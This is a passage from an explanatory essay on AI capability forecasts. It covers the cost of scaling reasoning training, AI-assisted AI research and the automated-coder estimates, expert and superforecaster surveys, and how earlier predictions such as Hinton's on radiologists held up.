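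The most encouraging result is from Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025), some of them at Anthropic. They had a model label a set of examples so that the labels were logically consistent and each was predictable from the others, and then trained it on those labels. On tests of mathematics and of common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. But the method did no better than guessing when they tried to teach the model an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, because nothing in its earlier training indicated that preference.

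These experiments are much simpler than Hinton's proposal that a model search through everything it believes. They suggest that consistency can draw out knowledge a model already has, but that a model can easily become consistent in useless ways. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check a proof, much as the rules of Go determine who won. Hinton's comparison with Go is therefore strongest in mathematics and weakest for questions that only an experiment can settle, such as what an unstudied enzyme does.

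### The cost of scaling reasoning

Training on checkable problems also has limits. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that it uses computation very inefficiently. A model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict of right or wrong, which contains at most one bit of information. In pretraining, it would have received a correction at every one of those tokens.

Ord also studied the charts OpenAI published with o1. To raise the model's AIME score from 20% to 80%, OpenAI had to give it about 100 times as much computation when it answered. By his reading, the same improvement through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training. He estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take roughly a million times as much.

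Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because it began as a small share of the computation used to train a model. If it takes up 1% of the total, making it ten times as large raises the total by only 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In July 2025 xAI reported that it had spent about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, so the period when companies could make such increases at little extra cost seemed to be nearly over.

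Epoch researcher Josh You agreed with part of this, writing in May 2025 that OpenAI's tenfold increase in reasoning training between o1 and o3 couldn't be repeated every few months for long. He expected growth in reasoning training to slow to the growth rate of computing power in general, perhaps within a year. A large study led by Devvrit Khatri at Meta also found that scores rise with more reinforcement learning and then level off, though at higher levels with some training methods than with others.

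But the slowdown hadn't appeared in Epoch AI's index by the summer of 2026. When Ord published his estimates in October 2025, the best score was 150.3. By June 2026 it had risen to 162.5, or by about 18 points a year, compared with 14 over the whole period since the first reasoning models. Each score is uncertain by around three points, so the true rate could have been as low as 10 or as high as 25. Even 10 points a year would be faster than models without reasoning training have improved.

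This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but Ord could still be right about the cost. The index doesn't show how much companies spent to gain each point, and some of the gain may have come from better pretraining. Brendan Halstead of AI Futures mentions a rumour that companies had a backlog of pretraining improvements to use up, which could have made progress in 2026 unusually fast.

Long chains of thought also cost money every time someone uses the model. If an answer that takes 100 times as much computation costs $10 instead of 10 cents, people will pay for it only when the question matters. However, Epoch found in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, the $10 answer would cost 10 cents after about 14 months, and at the slowest rate, after a little over two years.

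GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about $340 per game. The same fall in price would cut that to between $7 and $38 within a year, close to what the human testers received. High costs may therefore delay the use of a new ability by a year or two without preventing it. They would matter more if each new ability needed computation that no company could afford even once.

### AI that speeds up AI research

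Better methods could make up for a shortage of chips or text, and AI could help researchers find them. If each better model helps researchers build the next, progress could speed up even while spending slows. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which would be consistent with this, though scores across the whole industry were rising barely faster than before.

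AI Futures reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. A later METR study found a speed-up of 4% to 20%. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

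Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time coding and AI makes that part four times as fast. Their whole job becomes:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.43 times as fast

Even if coding took no time, the job would be only 1.67 times as fast. The researchers would also have to wait for their experiments, which need the same scarce chips as everything else. Naam found that OpenAI's agents improved slowly on the company's real research tasks between June and October, which is another reason to doubt that the loop has become powerful.

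AI Futures nevertheless uses the coding speed-up to forecast the "automated coder". Its April update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a simple version of the method, the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, and Kokotajlo guesses that the automated coder arrives when coding is 20 times as fast:

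months to wait = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's estimates. The others show what happens with different starting points, counting from August 2026.

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Months to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's survey) | 3.5 months | 9 | Spring 2027 |
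| 1.1 times (within METR's range) | 5 months | 38 | Autumn 2029 |

The result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well, but even the slowest row gives a date before 2030 because the method assumes steady doubling. The automated coder would never arrive if the speed-up levelled off at three times, for example because AI still couldn't tell which experiments were worth running.

There is a little evidence about how well AI can judge research directions. Halstead cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 did as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. He also thinks progress could stall if developers can't trust their models' output. AI Futures has changed its model of AI progress to allow for the time needed to train a new network after someone finds a better method, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely.

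### What forecasters expect

Forecasters who have considered all these limits still disagree by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When they were asked instead about every occupation becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second event shouldn't come 69 years after the first. Either the researchers hadn't thought through what their answers implied, or the word "occupation" made them think of obstacles that "task" didn't.

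The newest large survey uses a narrower definition. From April to May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about an AI system on sale to the public that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2047.

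Headlines often leave out the "if". An 80% chance that it happens this century, and an even chance of 2050 or earlier if it does, makes roughly a 40% chance by 2050. (This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

| Forecast by | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
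| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost | About 40% by 2050 (calculated) |
| Halstead, of the AI Futures Project | August 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its programmers than its AI | 60% by January 2030 |
| Todd | Early 2026 | AI can automate AI research and development | About 25% before 2029 |

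The last two rows concern AI overtaking people at only one kind of work, which Todd thinks could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. Someone could accept Halstead's 60% and still expect AI to take until 2050 to overtake people in most other professions, if the bottleneck is learning on the job or gathering data from the physical world.

To count as the "first general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system must be able to assemble a model car robotically, as well as pass a long conversation test and written exams. Forecasters' median estimate for its arrival moved from about 50 years away in 2020 to the early 2030s by the start of 2025. A system could therefore meet every other condition and still miss that date because it couldn't assemble the car.

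Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Progress could continue even if they are right, because developers can change their approach. They did so in 2024 with reasoning training, when progress from pretraining alone was slow.

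Governments and companies could also choose to slow down. AI Futures' dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* describes how, by the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace and President Trump opposed one. Hinton doubted the companies' sincerity, because they say they want regulation but tend to oppose any particular rule. If they did slow down, the fourth premise might fail for a reason unrelated to what models can learn.

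### How good earlier forecasts were

Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists, because within about five years AI would read scans better than they could. Ten years later, hospitals still have too few radiologists. At a conference in May 2026, Huang called the prediction partly right and deeply wrong. According to El Observador's *Por qué el jefe de Nvidia mira a los radiólogos* (2026), he said AI could now read scans better than any human, but that reading scans was only one task in a job whose purpose was to diagnose and help patients. Hospitals could now do more scans and earn more from them, so they wanted more radiologists.

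By September, Huang was calling the record of people who predict an AI catastrophe "literally horrible" and dismissing Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster as unscientific (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Hinton had called such numbers a "wild guess" a month earlier. Hinton also said that Huang has a large financial interest in AI not slowing down. That is true, but it doesn't make the radiology forecast any more accurate.

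The engineer Bryan Cantrill argues in *Fool's Expertise* (2026) that the mistake shows why Hinton's authority doesn't extend very far. Hinton was making claims well outside his field, Cantrill says, and would have learned by asking radiologists that they do much more than interpret images.

Hinton largely agrees. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he explains that his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of reading scans. He also failed to foresee that cheaper scans would mean more scans. For example, if AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan but hospitals do three times as many scans, they need 50% more radiologist time. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, though on "a much slower time scale" than he predicted, with radiologists helping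 on a few tricky cases and talking to patients.

Even the part of the forecast that Huang accepts came true more slowly than he suggests, at least for chatbots. In 2025, nine years after Hinton's forecast, *Radiology's Last Exam* compared radiologists with GPT-5, a leading general-purpose model, on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Newer models have probably improved, and specialised programs do much better on the conditions they are trained to find.

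Forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have tended to be too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of hard maths problems. The forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. Google's model reached that level in July 2025.

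The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panels have had the same trouble. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the best model would have an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier report from the institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

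Hinton expected an ability to change a profession sooner than it did, while the experts underestimated how quickly models would pass tests. These errors concern different things, so they don't cancel out. Experts who expect general AI around 2050 may therefore be predicting models' abilities too late, but still be close to right about when those models will do most of people's work.

People who expected very fast progress have predicted test results more accurately, but not perfectly. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August 2026 AI Futures compared the scenario with events and found that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automated coding, but China did not merge its AI projects by the middle of the year, as the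 scenario had predicted it would. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, Kokotajlo calculates, it would arrive in early 2028.

The group graded its own work and chose which predictions to count. Its earlier forecasting model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder, but Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 because he expected the model to have flaws nobody had noticed. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, and he still adds some time to the new model's dates for the same reason.
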